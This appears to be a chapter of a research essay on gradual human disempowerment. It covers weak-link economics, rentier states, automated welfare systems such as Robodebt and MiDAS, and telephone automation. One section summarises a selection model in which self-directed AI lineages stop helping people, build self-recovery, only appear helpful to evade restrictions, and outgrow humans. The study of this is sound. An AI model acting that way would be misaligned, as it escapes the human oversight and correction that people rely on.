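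Another objection is that people could benefit from handing decisions to aligned AI, meaning AI that does what they want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI might even increase people's effective control. It suggests that society could deal with problems as they emerge, and guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Some critics add that everyone could have an AI representative that looks after their interests and warns them in time.

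*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* answers that good advice often goes unheeded. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still done too little. Kulveit and colleagues also hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because competition can reward choices that harm everyone. If a lender's rivals gain customers by dropping human review, an honest AI adviser may correctly tell the lender to do the same. Representatives might help lenders agree on a rule against this, but enforcing it would still take resources. An AI representative gives its owner information and negotiating skill, but nothing that the other side needs.

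### Why a bottleneck can raise people's pay

Economists have a reason to expect the remaining human work to become more valuable as machines improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls the tasks that hold back production "weak links". A computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) recounts that the idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

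Suppose a lender's output, Y, depends on the amount of review that people do, h, and the amount of file preparation that machines do, m:

Y = 2hm/(h + m).

With h = 1 and m = 1, output is 1. Raising m to 99 lifts output only to 1.98, and no amount of file preparation can lift it to 2. The speed-up formula for AI and human review has the same kind of limit. A competitive market pays each unit of an input what one more unit would add to output, so people receive a share m/(h + m) of the income. As m rises from 1 to 99, their share rises from 50% to 99% and their income from 0.5 to 1.96, though they do the same work as before.

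The share collapses once machines can also do the review. The table assumes that a unit of machine review is as good as a unit of human review.

| Review by people | Review by machines | File preparation | Output | People's income | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 99 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 3.92 | 1.92 | 49% |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 18.2 | 1.65 | 9% |
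| 1 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.5% |

People's share of income falls much faster than their income. When machines supply half the review, human reviewers earn almost as much as before and may notice little change, but they already receive less than half of the total. In the last row, they earn the same as they did at the start, but the economy is 99 times as large.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a general version of this model. Its key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The lender's formula has an elasticity of 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes weak links matter even more. Under their formula, if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a third of national income, roughly half of all paid labour, total output would rise by only about 19%.

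Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates fit the idea of weak links. Between 1950 and 2023, the share of tasks that machines perform in the US private business sector rose from 33% to 81%. The share of income going to capital, which includes machines, rose only from 35% to 42%, so labour still received 58%. The task figures are rough, since they come from asking an AI system to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. The paper is also a preliminary draft.

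Labour's long-run share of income depends on whether machines learn to do the last few tasks. In one version of the model, machines never learn to do 3% of tasks, and labour's share eventually approaches 100%. In another, they learn to do everything within a finite time, and labour's share falls to zero. In a third, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and labour keeps about 63% of income. When Jones and Tonetti base the speed of improvement on the private business sector, growth is almost the same in all three versions for the next 75 years. When they base it on the computer industry, which improves much faster, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Healthy growth today is therefore weak evidence of whether people will remain a bottleneck.

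### Being paid without deciding

People can earn a high income from reviewing and still have little influence. In the lender's formula, h measures how much review people do, regardless of what they decide, so even nominal oversight can pay well. Similarly, a notary may earn a good living from signatures that hardly ever change a sale. Jurors can send someone to prison, though they receive only a small allowance.

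Scarcity gives people bargaining power, because output in the formula falls to zero without any review. But they have to act together to use it. If 100 reviewers share the work equally, one resignation cuts output by only about 1%, while a strike by all of them would stop it. A union of reviewers could demand enough time to read each file, which would protect their influence, or it could demand higher pay instead.

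Scarcity also makes people a target for replacement. In the table, a lender can raise its output fifty-fold, from 1.98 to 99, if its machines learn to do 98 units of review. When file preparation was as scarce as review, the same 98 units would have raised output only from 1 to 1.98.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their people's work. In 1970, the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state", one funded largely by payments from abroad for a natural resource. Many political scientists think such a state has less need to bargain with its citizens, because it can keep taxes low, pay for popular services and still afford a strong police force. Kulveit and colleagues predict a similar effect if governments come to depend on taxing AI profits.

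The evidence is mixed. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and some other factors. But countries with oil differ from those without it in many ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead compared countries with their own pasts, using records from as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship.

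Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy after that change but not before it. This supports the argument about dependence, since oil should free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. Thad Dunning has argued that oil can help democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less reason to fear that voters will tax them.

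Comparisons within one country avoid some of these difficulties. Luis Martínez studied Colombian municipalities, where local revenue rose in some years because of higher property taxes and in others because of oil royalties. The tax money improved local public services more than the same amount of royalties did. Residents may watch money they paid themselves more closely, or they may simply know less about how much their town receives in royalties.

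Norway is the best-known exception. More than half a century of oil has not made its government noticeably less accountable. When Norway found a large oil field in 1969, it already had a long-established parliament, universal suffrage, a professional civil service and a free press. It taxes oil profits heavily and puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Under a guideline that parliament adopted in 2001, governments should spend only the fund's expected annual return, now estimated at 3%. Ordinary taxes still pay for most public services.

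Norway is evidence that strong institutions can survive a large income that does not depend on voters. It is weaker evidence about a fully automated economy, because the Norwegian state still needs its people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even the most autocratic oil states need people in some of these roles. If the comparison holds, it suggests that timing matters a great deal, since Norway had checks on its government before the oil money arrived.

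### When does helping people pay?

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test this idea with a mathematical model and find that dependence alone is not enough. If some AI systems make people better off, and people then support all AI systems equally, the unhelpful ones get the same support without the burden of helping. Natural selection favours helpful systems only if people direct their support to them.

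In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage, such as a company's family of models. Each generation is a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year, in which an instance earns resources that can be used to create new instances. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of these resources for a service to people, such as public health or the upkeep of infrastructure, while a self-directed instance uses them all to copy itself. Lo and Zhao first leave out direct human control over copying, so this part of the model is close to the "ecosystem" in the debate about breeders and ecosystems.

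Instances in a lineage share model weights, data centres and power supplies, so one shock can disable them all. A shock occurs in each cycle with probability p, and the instances then need people to restore them. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 they restore only aligned instances, and at s = 0.5 they are equally likely to restore either kind.

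Let f be the share of a lineage's instances that act in the aligned way. Let v be the number of instances that survive for each one people restore, u the number that the lineage can save for each instance without help, and n the number of copies a self-directed instance makes in a normal cycle. If people help only after shocks, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

p log[u + (1 − s)v + f(2s − 1)v] + (1 − p) log[n(1 − fc)].

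A larger f brings more restoration in cycles with a shock, which the first part of the formula covers, but means fewer copies in normal cycles, which the second part covers. Selection favours the f that makes the sum of the two parts largest. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so a single cycle with no survivors ends a lineage however well it did before.

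In one of Lo and Zhao's cases, a shock occurs in 2% of cycles and alignment uses 10% of an instance's resources. If people restore only aligned instances and a lineage cannot restore itself, the best f is p/c = 2%/10% = 20%. The table compares lineages of equal initial size after 100 cycles that include two shocks.

| Aligned share | Copies in a normal cycle, compared with none aligned | Share restored after a shock | Size after 100 cycles, compared with the best |
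|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | Extinct |
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 98% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.6% |

Alignment works like insurance for the lineage. A lineage with no alignment does best until the first shock, then disappears. A fully aligned lineage loses almost nothing in a shock but falls far behind in the 98 normal cycles.

### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI must stay

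The favoured share falls when people make mistakes about whom to restore, because self-directed instances then receive some of the insurance for free. It also falls when a lineage can restore itself. The full formula is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(u/v)/(2s − 1),

or zero if the result is negative. With the same 2% and 10% as before, it gives these values:

| People's accuracy, s | Self-restoration compared with human restoration, u/v | Favoured aligned share |
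|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Even if AI cannot restore itself at all, selection favours no alignment unless people are right more than about 85.5% of the time. Once AI can restore itself about 20% as well as people can, selection favours no alignment, however accurate people are. AI systems can therefore stop gaining anything from helping people while still depending on them for most of their recovery.

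Steady rewards are more effective than rescue alone. If people also give helpful systems extra resources in normal cycles, and these at least make up for what the systems give up by helping, selection favours full alignment. In this case, a reward worth 10% of a normal cycle's resources would be enough if people always identified helpful systems correctly. If they were right 95% of the time, the reward would have to be about 11%.

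A lineage could also invest in its own recovery, for example by building spare data centres that need no human staff. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours whichever protection restores more per unit of resources, and switches abruptly when the other becomes more efficient. If each unit of resources put into alignment yields nine units of restoration and each unit put into self-recovery yields eight, no lineage gains by investing in self-recovery. Once self-recovery yields ten, the share of resources that selection favours putting into alignment drops to zero. A gradual improvement in self-recovery technology could therefore change lineages' behaviour suddenly.

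### A fixed amount of help for more and more AI

People's support can also be spread too thin, even if neither the technology nor their judgment gets worse. Suppose people can restore only a fixed total number of instances after each shock, AI can initially restore itself 5% as well as people can, and accuracy is perfect. The favoured aligned share is then about 15%. If the number of instances doubles, each receives half as much human help, so AI can restore itself 10% as well as people can and the share falls to 10%. A second doubling brings the share below 1%, and a third brings it to zero.

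Whether alignment can return depends on whether AI can keep growing without people. If it can, the number of AIs eventually stays so high that alignment disappears for good. Otherwise, shocks keep reducing that number, human help again matters to each surviving AI, and alignment may return for a while.

### Who bothers to reward well?

Telling helpful AI systems from unhelpful ones takes time and money, but the benefits may reach everyone, as with what economists call a public good. In the model, some people judge carefully before they restore a system, and others restore systems at random. If both groups benefit equally from helpful AI, the careful ones still spend the extra time and money, so they leave fewer descendants or, in a looser reading, fewer imitators. Careful judgment then dies out, and alignment is lost as a result. Policing in insect colonies has the same weakness.

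A private benefit from judging carefully can preserve the habit, but only if enough people already have it. With the earlier figures of 2% and 10%, and AI that cannot restore itself, at least 71% of people must judge perfectly before selection favours any alignment. Below that level, a newcomer who starts judging carefully takes on extra effort for no benefit. As the share of careful people rises past 71%, alignment increases, which can eventually make care worth the effort. A buyers' association that tested AI systems for all its members could spread that effort, and Lo and Zhao accept that institutions may behave differently from the individuals in their model.

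The paper applies the same reasoning to people's ability to manage without AI. Keeping that ability puts people at a disadvantage, but it helps when AI systems fail. The share of people that selection would keep independent equals the chance of such a failure in a human generation divided by the size of the disadvantage. If the chance is 10% and the disadvantage is 30%, a third of people keep the ability. As AI becomes more reliable, that share shrinks, and so does people's power to restrict AI systems that behave badly.

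### Enough help to survive?

Selection may favour AI that gives people some help, but less than they need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity speeds up human population growth, self-directed activity slows it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. Suppose one unit of self-directed activity does half as much harm as one unit of aligned activity does good. If the effects can grow without limit, people need at least a third of all AI activity to be aligned. In the main example, 20% is aligned, so the benefit is 0.2 and the harm is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which outweighs it. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually declines towards zero, even though every successful AI lineage is still partly helpful.

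Butler's idea holds in one extreme case of the model, where AI cannot restore itself at all and human help falls to zero as the human population does. AI cannot wipe people out in this case, because as the population falls, people restore fewer AI systems, each shock destroys more AI, and the harm to people shrinks. The population can still decline severely and repeatedly.

If AI can restore itself well enough to outgrow people, chance may decide whether alignment reaches the level people need. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories from the same starting point. In their model, a growing human population could restore more systems, which made alignment more worthwhile. Alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52% of the histories. In one history that went well, AI suffered five shocks in the first generation, compared with one in a history that went badly.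 The five shocks slowed AI's growth and gave the human population time to increase.

People could also restrict the copying of systems they consider unhelpful, but if they sometimes misjudge systems, severe penalties can favour those that only appear helpful or that evade the restrictions. Even if the restrictions produce real alignment, it may not last after they end. If helping uses 5% of a system's resources and people then support all systems equally, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 cycles.

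### What the results depend on

These conclusions rest on several strong assumptions:

- A lineage passes on its behaviour from one cycle to the next, and its success depends on how many instances it produces. Companies that design new models, and may compete for customers who want helpful ones, do not appear as separate actors.
- Instances in a lineage choose their actions independently. If they all acted alike, selection would favour either full alignment or none. With the 2% and 10%, AI would then have to restore itself less than 0.6% as well as people can for alignment to win, compared with about 20% otherwise.
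- A shock hits the whole lineage, and nothing survives it without restoration. If many instances usually survived, they would have less need of insurance.
- Most results treat AI behaviour as if it reached the favoured share at once. In three simulated cases with 50 cycles per human generation, it took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close.
- The effects of AI on human population growth are assumed, with no account of production, prices or politics behind them.

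Nobody has measured the main quantities. To see how much they matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming AI could not restore itself. Alignment reached the level people needed in 2.4% of the combinations. When people also gave helpful systems a reward worth 20% of a normal cycle's resources, the figure rose to 36.4%. Because the ranges are guesses, neither percentage is the probability of a good outcome, but the difference suggests that regular rewards protect people better than their own power to refuse a rescue does.

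## What happened to human decisions when government offices were automated?

A law on benefits or taxes reaches most people through an official who applies it to their case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of such officials, from police officers to welfare workers, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Officials have discretion, the freedom to decide an individual case on its merits. No rulebook covers every case, and they have more cases than time, so they settle into routines and decide whose explanation to believe. If he was right, an office that automates its casework changes its policy, even if the law stays the same.

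### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how automation changed two Dutch offices. The first awarded student grants. Before automation, its officials decided whether applicants were gifted enough and poor enough, and often knew them personally. They phoned students to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. Their decisions could also be arbitrary. The office gave one girl less than a boy would have received because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department refused a student he had seen arriving by car.

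The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But a computer could print decisions only if they fell into standard categories, so the office had to standardise how it assessed cases, and therefore what information it collected. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had awarded grants. A person assessed a case only if the student objected. From about 1996, the clerks began to disappear too, as students entered their own data.

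The change was more sudden at the second office, which handled traffic fines. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. If the driver still refused to pay, a judge decided. A new law then moved these offences out of criminal law. Cameras recorded number plates, and a central agency's computer sent out fixed fines without anyone looking at the case. At first, the notices didn't include the agency's telephone number. Under the old system, a driver who could show that a road sign had been missing might get a reduction, but the new law didn't allow this.

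Bovens and Zouridis found that discretion in both offices had moved to the system designers and legal staff who turned statutes into code, because they had to define vague terms and decide which databases to connect. The designers of the student grant system, for example, built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. A designer's mistaken reading of a law affects every file, not just those one caseworker handles. Politicians had approved the new rules and paid for the computers, but they never explicitly debated whether they wanted discretion to shift in this way.

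The change had benefits. For example, an automated system cannot look out of the window to see who owns a car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions became legally sounder when software supported the official fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that an office where people work from a screen may be the worst of the three arrangements. If so, adding a person to an automated process does not always make it safer.

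Their account covers only large offices that handle thousands of similar cases under "if this, then that" rules. A teacher's or nurse's work is much harder to reduce to such rules.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. Before Robodebt, when the two did not match, an official investigated before claiming any money back, for instance by asking the employer for payslips. Robodebt replaced that investigation with software that spread the annual income evenly over the year, and recipients had to prove the result wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, noted in 2023 that some of the debts went back to the financial year 2010–11.

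An invented example shows how averaging creates a false debt. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She reports her income correctly and owes nothing. But the software averages her income to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. It then issues a demand for 13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

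The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the government adopted it in the 2015 budget to save billions of dollars. Without the investigation, the department could raise as many debts in a week as it previously had in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Another department warned in January and February 2015 that averaging might need a change in the law. On 20 February, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this. But the Royal Commission found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

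The scheme involved staff at some stages. According to BTW Media, it began with a manual phase in 2015, went online in 2016 and later involved staff more again. An official who applied the averaged figure without checking it would have reached the same wrong result as the software. The safeguard was the search for payslips, so officials who no longer did it added little.

Critics had attacked the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator. During that time, oversight bodies held several inquiries and many tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those decisions came from the tribunal's lowest tier, which did not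 publish them or set binding precedents, so the department could cancel one person's debt and keep sending the same notices to everyone else.

A caseworker who lost several such appeals might have started asking for payslips again, but the software that had replaced the officials could not. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission called the software "extremely rigid", because its rules stayed frozen until a person changed them.

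A Federal Court case ended averaging. Deanna Amato, a recipient, challenged her debt, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it was unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts that relied on averaging. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). After the Royal Commission reported, the government created thousands of permanent public service posts to bring people back into the work.

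### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency removed a different judgment, whether a claimant had meant to cheat. The 2008 recession had left the agency heavily in debt, and in 2010 it owed the US government $3.8 billion (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). State auditors then put the cost of the agency's mistakes and missed fraud at $260 million (Michigan Public, 2011, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*). In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS.

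According to the court record in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court, Eastern District of Michigan), the consulting firm CSG advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. CSG still suggested that the software propose a decision, an examiner make it, and a manager approve any departure from the software's proposal. The agency instead let the software decide many cases alone.

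The process started when an employer's wage records did not match a claim:

- MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.
- If no answer came, it recorded intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant denied any intent.
- It sent notices demanding repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.
- If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it could have tax refunds intercepted, and the agency then garnished wages.

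The software could not determine whether claimants had intended to mislead the agency. It treated a failure to reply as proof that they had, though many had moved or stopped checking their online accounts after finding work. Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire about why she had left a job. A year later, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. The Michigan League for Public Policy (2020), an advocacy group, argued in a court brief that Michigan law already required the agency to appoint "representatives" to examine claims.

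The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-repeated error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the computer's findings. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not tried to cheat, and the software could not distinguish these cases from fraud.

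The lower rate in the second row suggests that investigators prevented many errors, though the comparison is imperfect because the agency did not choose at random which cases they saw. A reversal rate of 44% is still very high. One possible reason, based on the court record, is that staff who made fraud findings could use the same logic trees as the software, which counted a missing answer as fraud. Even when the agency said that an examiner had made a decision, the record sometimes cast doubt on this. In one claimant's file, the decisions went through within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and were labeled "batch", which meant an automatic change.

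Appeals helped the people who made them. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But appeals resolved just 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. By Manheim and Homewood's measure, judges detected errors very well but had tiny coverage. They also became the new bottleneck, with the backlog of unemployment appeals of all kinds growing to more than 26,000 cases by April 2015.

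The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. According to a second opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the director gave the order because staff told her that the system found fraud too often. By then, claimants had sued and the press had reported their stories. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had earlier recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". In September 2015, the U.S. Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings, and the director disputed this.

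A 2017 settlement bound the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to have trained staff review fraud cases (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The state later banned fraud findings based only on a computer-detected mismatch. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could sue for damages, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024.

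### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Bovens and Zouridis had recommended hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when its result would be plainly unjust. Three years later, the Netherlands passed a law on income-related allowances without any such clause. Under this law, the tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare, and the parents had to pay the rest. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the allowance for the entire year.

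Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the allowance covers €10,000, and a mother can document only €1,500 of the €2,000 she should have paid. The missing €500 is about 4% of the costs, so under a proportional rule the authority would reclaim about 4% of the allowance, or €417. Under its all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed the full €10,000. An official who saw how unfair this was could still have no power to lower the sum.

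After Dutch television showed in 2013 how gangs had used Bulgarian migrants to claim allowances with false addresses, ministers and members of parliament demanded a tougher line. The authority expected its extra work against fraud to pay for itself. When it suspected a childcare agency, it could stop the allowances of all the parents who used that agency before anyone had examined their cases individually. From 2013, a self-learning model also scored applications for risk. Staff had to check those with the highest scores, but the model gave them no reason for a score, as Amnesty International described in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. Staff were involved throughout, but they did little to assess each family's circumstances, which would have protected parents.

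Here too an internal warning failed. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority that year. But the country's highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing rule and did not change its position until October 2019. Before then, human judges heard parents' appeals but also declined to weigh their circumstances.

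Persistent lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament eventually exposed the affair. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed the legislature and the administrative judges as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. By then, parliament had added a hardship clause to the law. The state has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims.

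### Polish clerks who rarely disagreed

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. A clerk at a labour office interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which calculated the category. People in the third category, supposedly the furthest from finding work, were eligible for very little help. The clerk could change the result, so the computer's role was formally advisory.

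Clerks changed the category in 0.58% of cases. As a rough test of their influence, a rule that accepted every result would have left more than 99% of categories the same. The computer may usually have been right, although 44% of the labour offices called the system useless in their daily work. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, and AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, reported that clerks rarely changed the category because they had little time to consider each case, feared trouble with their supervisors if they did, and tended to believe that the computer was objective.

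The figure may understate the clerks' influence, since a clerk who wanted a different category could also record the answers differently. But that kind of discretion leaves no trace that an unemployed person could challenge or an auditor could check.

This system also ended through outside intervention. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the government needed a proper statutory basis for the data it collected. Parliament abolished the categories in 2019. The ruling concerned data, and in the five years the system ran, nobody had given the clerks any more real power to disagree with it.

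### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

Staff at the child abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept much more influence. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 a statistical model has given them a score from 1 to 20 that uses public records to estimate how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

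A software fault created a natural experiment by making the model miscalculate part of its input for some time. Screeners unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their 2020 paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners changed their decisions once they had the tool, but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

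A second study, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), covered four years of decisions at the same hotline. The screeners disagreed with the model in about a third of cases. If the county had followed the model alone, it would have investigated reports about Black and white children at rates 20 percentage points apart. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. Neither study shows that children were safer as a result. Safety is hard to measure because the county learns much less about families it does not investigate.

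The difference from Poland probably has more to do with what the screeners knew. A screener has heard the caller describe what happened, while the model has only the records. The Polish clerk's interview consisted largely of the questions that the computer scored. The need for a supervisor's approval does not explain the difference, since the screeners needed it to override high scores and still overruled wrong ones. This fits the explanation for why mitochondria keep some of their genes, in which a part retains control because it can respond to something that the centre cannot detect. The screeners' influence may therefore shrink if the county ever feeds the content of calls into the model.

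### Removal without rivals

Each of these cases fits one or more of the four outcomes for a human decision point.

| Case | What happened to the human step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch student grants | Officials first accepted the computer's decisions, then disappeared | Nominal, then gone; discretion moved to designers |
| Dutch traffic fines | A fixed fine replaced three successive human judgments | Gone, except on appeal; discretion moved to lawmakers and designers |
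| Robodebt | The department stopped investigating before it claimed a debt | Gone in the online phase; at best nominal where staff applied the average |
| MiDAS | Software judged intent, or staff could apply the same logic trees | Gone in most cases, weakened in the rest |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Staff and judges could not or would not weigh circumstances | Nominal |
| Polish job seekers | Clerks changed 0.58% of results | Nominal |
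| Allegheny County | Screeners disagreed with about a third of scores | Stays, with real influence |

None of these agencies had a competitor. Governments removed or weakened the human step to meet savings targets, cut the cost of handling cases, or respond to public anger about fraud. People can therefore lose their influence over decisions even without competition between firms.

In one respect, the agencies had worse incentives than the lender that drops a review because it counts only its own losses. A lender loses money on most of its bad loans, but when a welfare agency wrongly claims a debt and the recipient pays, the mistake appears in its budget as a saving. A $50 investigation that prevents a false claim for $5,000 makes the budget look $5,050 worse. More accurate reviewers therefore cost the agency more, at least until a court orders refunds.

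Three of these cases are well known because they were scandals, so together they don't show how often automation goes wrong. The Netherlands has sent out millions of speeding fines without a comparable scandal, probably in part because a camera can measure speed directly, while no database records whether a claimant meant to cheat.

Where the damage was serious, correction was slow and depended heavily on outsiders. In all three scandals, departments received legal warnings from their own staff or from colleagues, but acted on them only after outside pressure had built up, if at all. Appeals helped few of the people affected, and in the Netherlands judges upheld the harsh rule for years. A single budget decision removed human investigation from Robodebt, and reversing it took a federal court case, a class action and a royal commission. The consequences for those in charge took even longer.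 *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which reports the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, came out in March 2026, eleven years after the scheme began.

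## What happened to human decisions when exchanges, telephone networks and cockpits were automated?

Australia removed human investigators from its debt claims with a single budget decision, but American telephone companies took almost 90 years to replace their operators after an inventor built an automatic switch. Stock exchanges changed much faster. Airliner cockpits, which once had a crew of five, now have two.

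### Why telephone operators lasted so long

In the early telephone network, a caller lifted the receiver, a light came on at a switchboard, and an operator asked for the number and plugged in a wire. In a large city she usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other party. By the 1920s AT&T, which ran most of the US network, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up over half its workforce.

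Callers rarely wanted the operator's judgment, and some distrusted it. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, allegedly found that his local operator, the wife of a competitor, was redirecting his calls. In 1889 he invented a switch that connected calls without an operator. AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on California's Santa Catalina Island. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why AT&T took so long to automate.

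AT&T had a strong reason to hurry, because its switchboards had become a bottleneck. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have over a billion. As cities grew, operators had to learn more exchanges and pass calls through more operators, and AT&T feared that it would run out of suitable young women to hire.

But AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found that automatic switches neither saved much money nor improved service, and the switches took more than another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. The rest of the business had also developed around operators.

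| What relied on the operator | What had to change |
|---|---|
| Telephones without dials | Every customer needed a new telephone and had to learn to use it |
| Numbers that began with the name of an exchange | AT&T put letters on the dial, so that a caller could dial the start of "Pennsylvania" as 7-3-6 |
| Bills based on tickets that operators wrote | Other workers had to time and record calls |
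| Help with wrong numbers, information and emergencies | Exchanges needed separate services for each |
| Prices based largely on wages | Regulators had to approve prices for a business with more equipment and fewer staff |
| Buildings wired for switchboards | Exchanges had to rewire them or move |

Preparing a telephone exchange for automation usually took two or three years. Workers then cut the wires to the switchboard and connected the machines in a few minutes. The team that built Syn57 worked in a similar order, changing whatever used a codon before giving up the codon.

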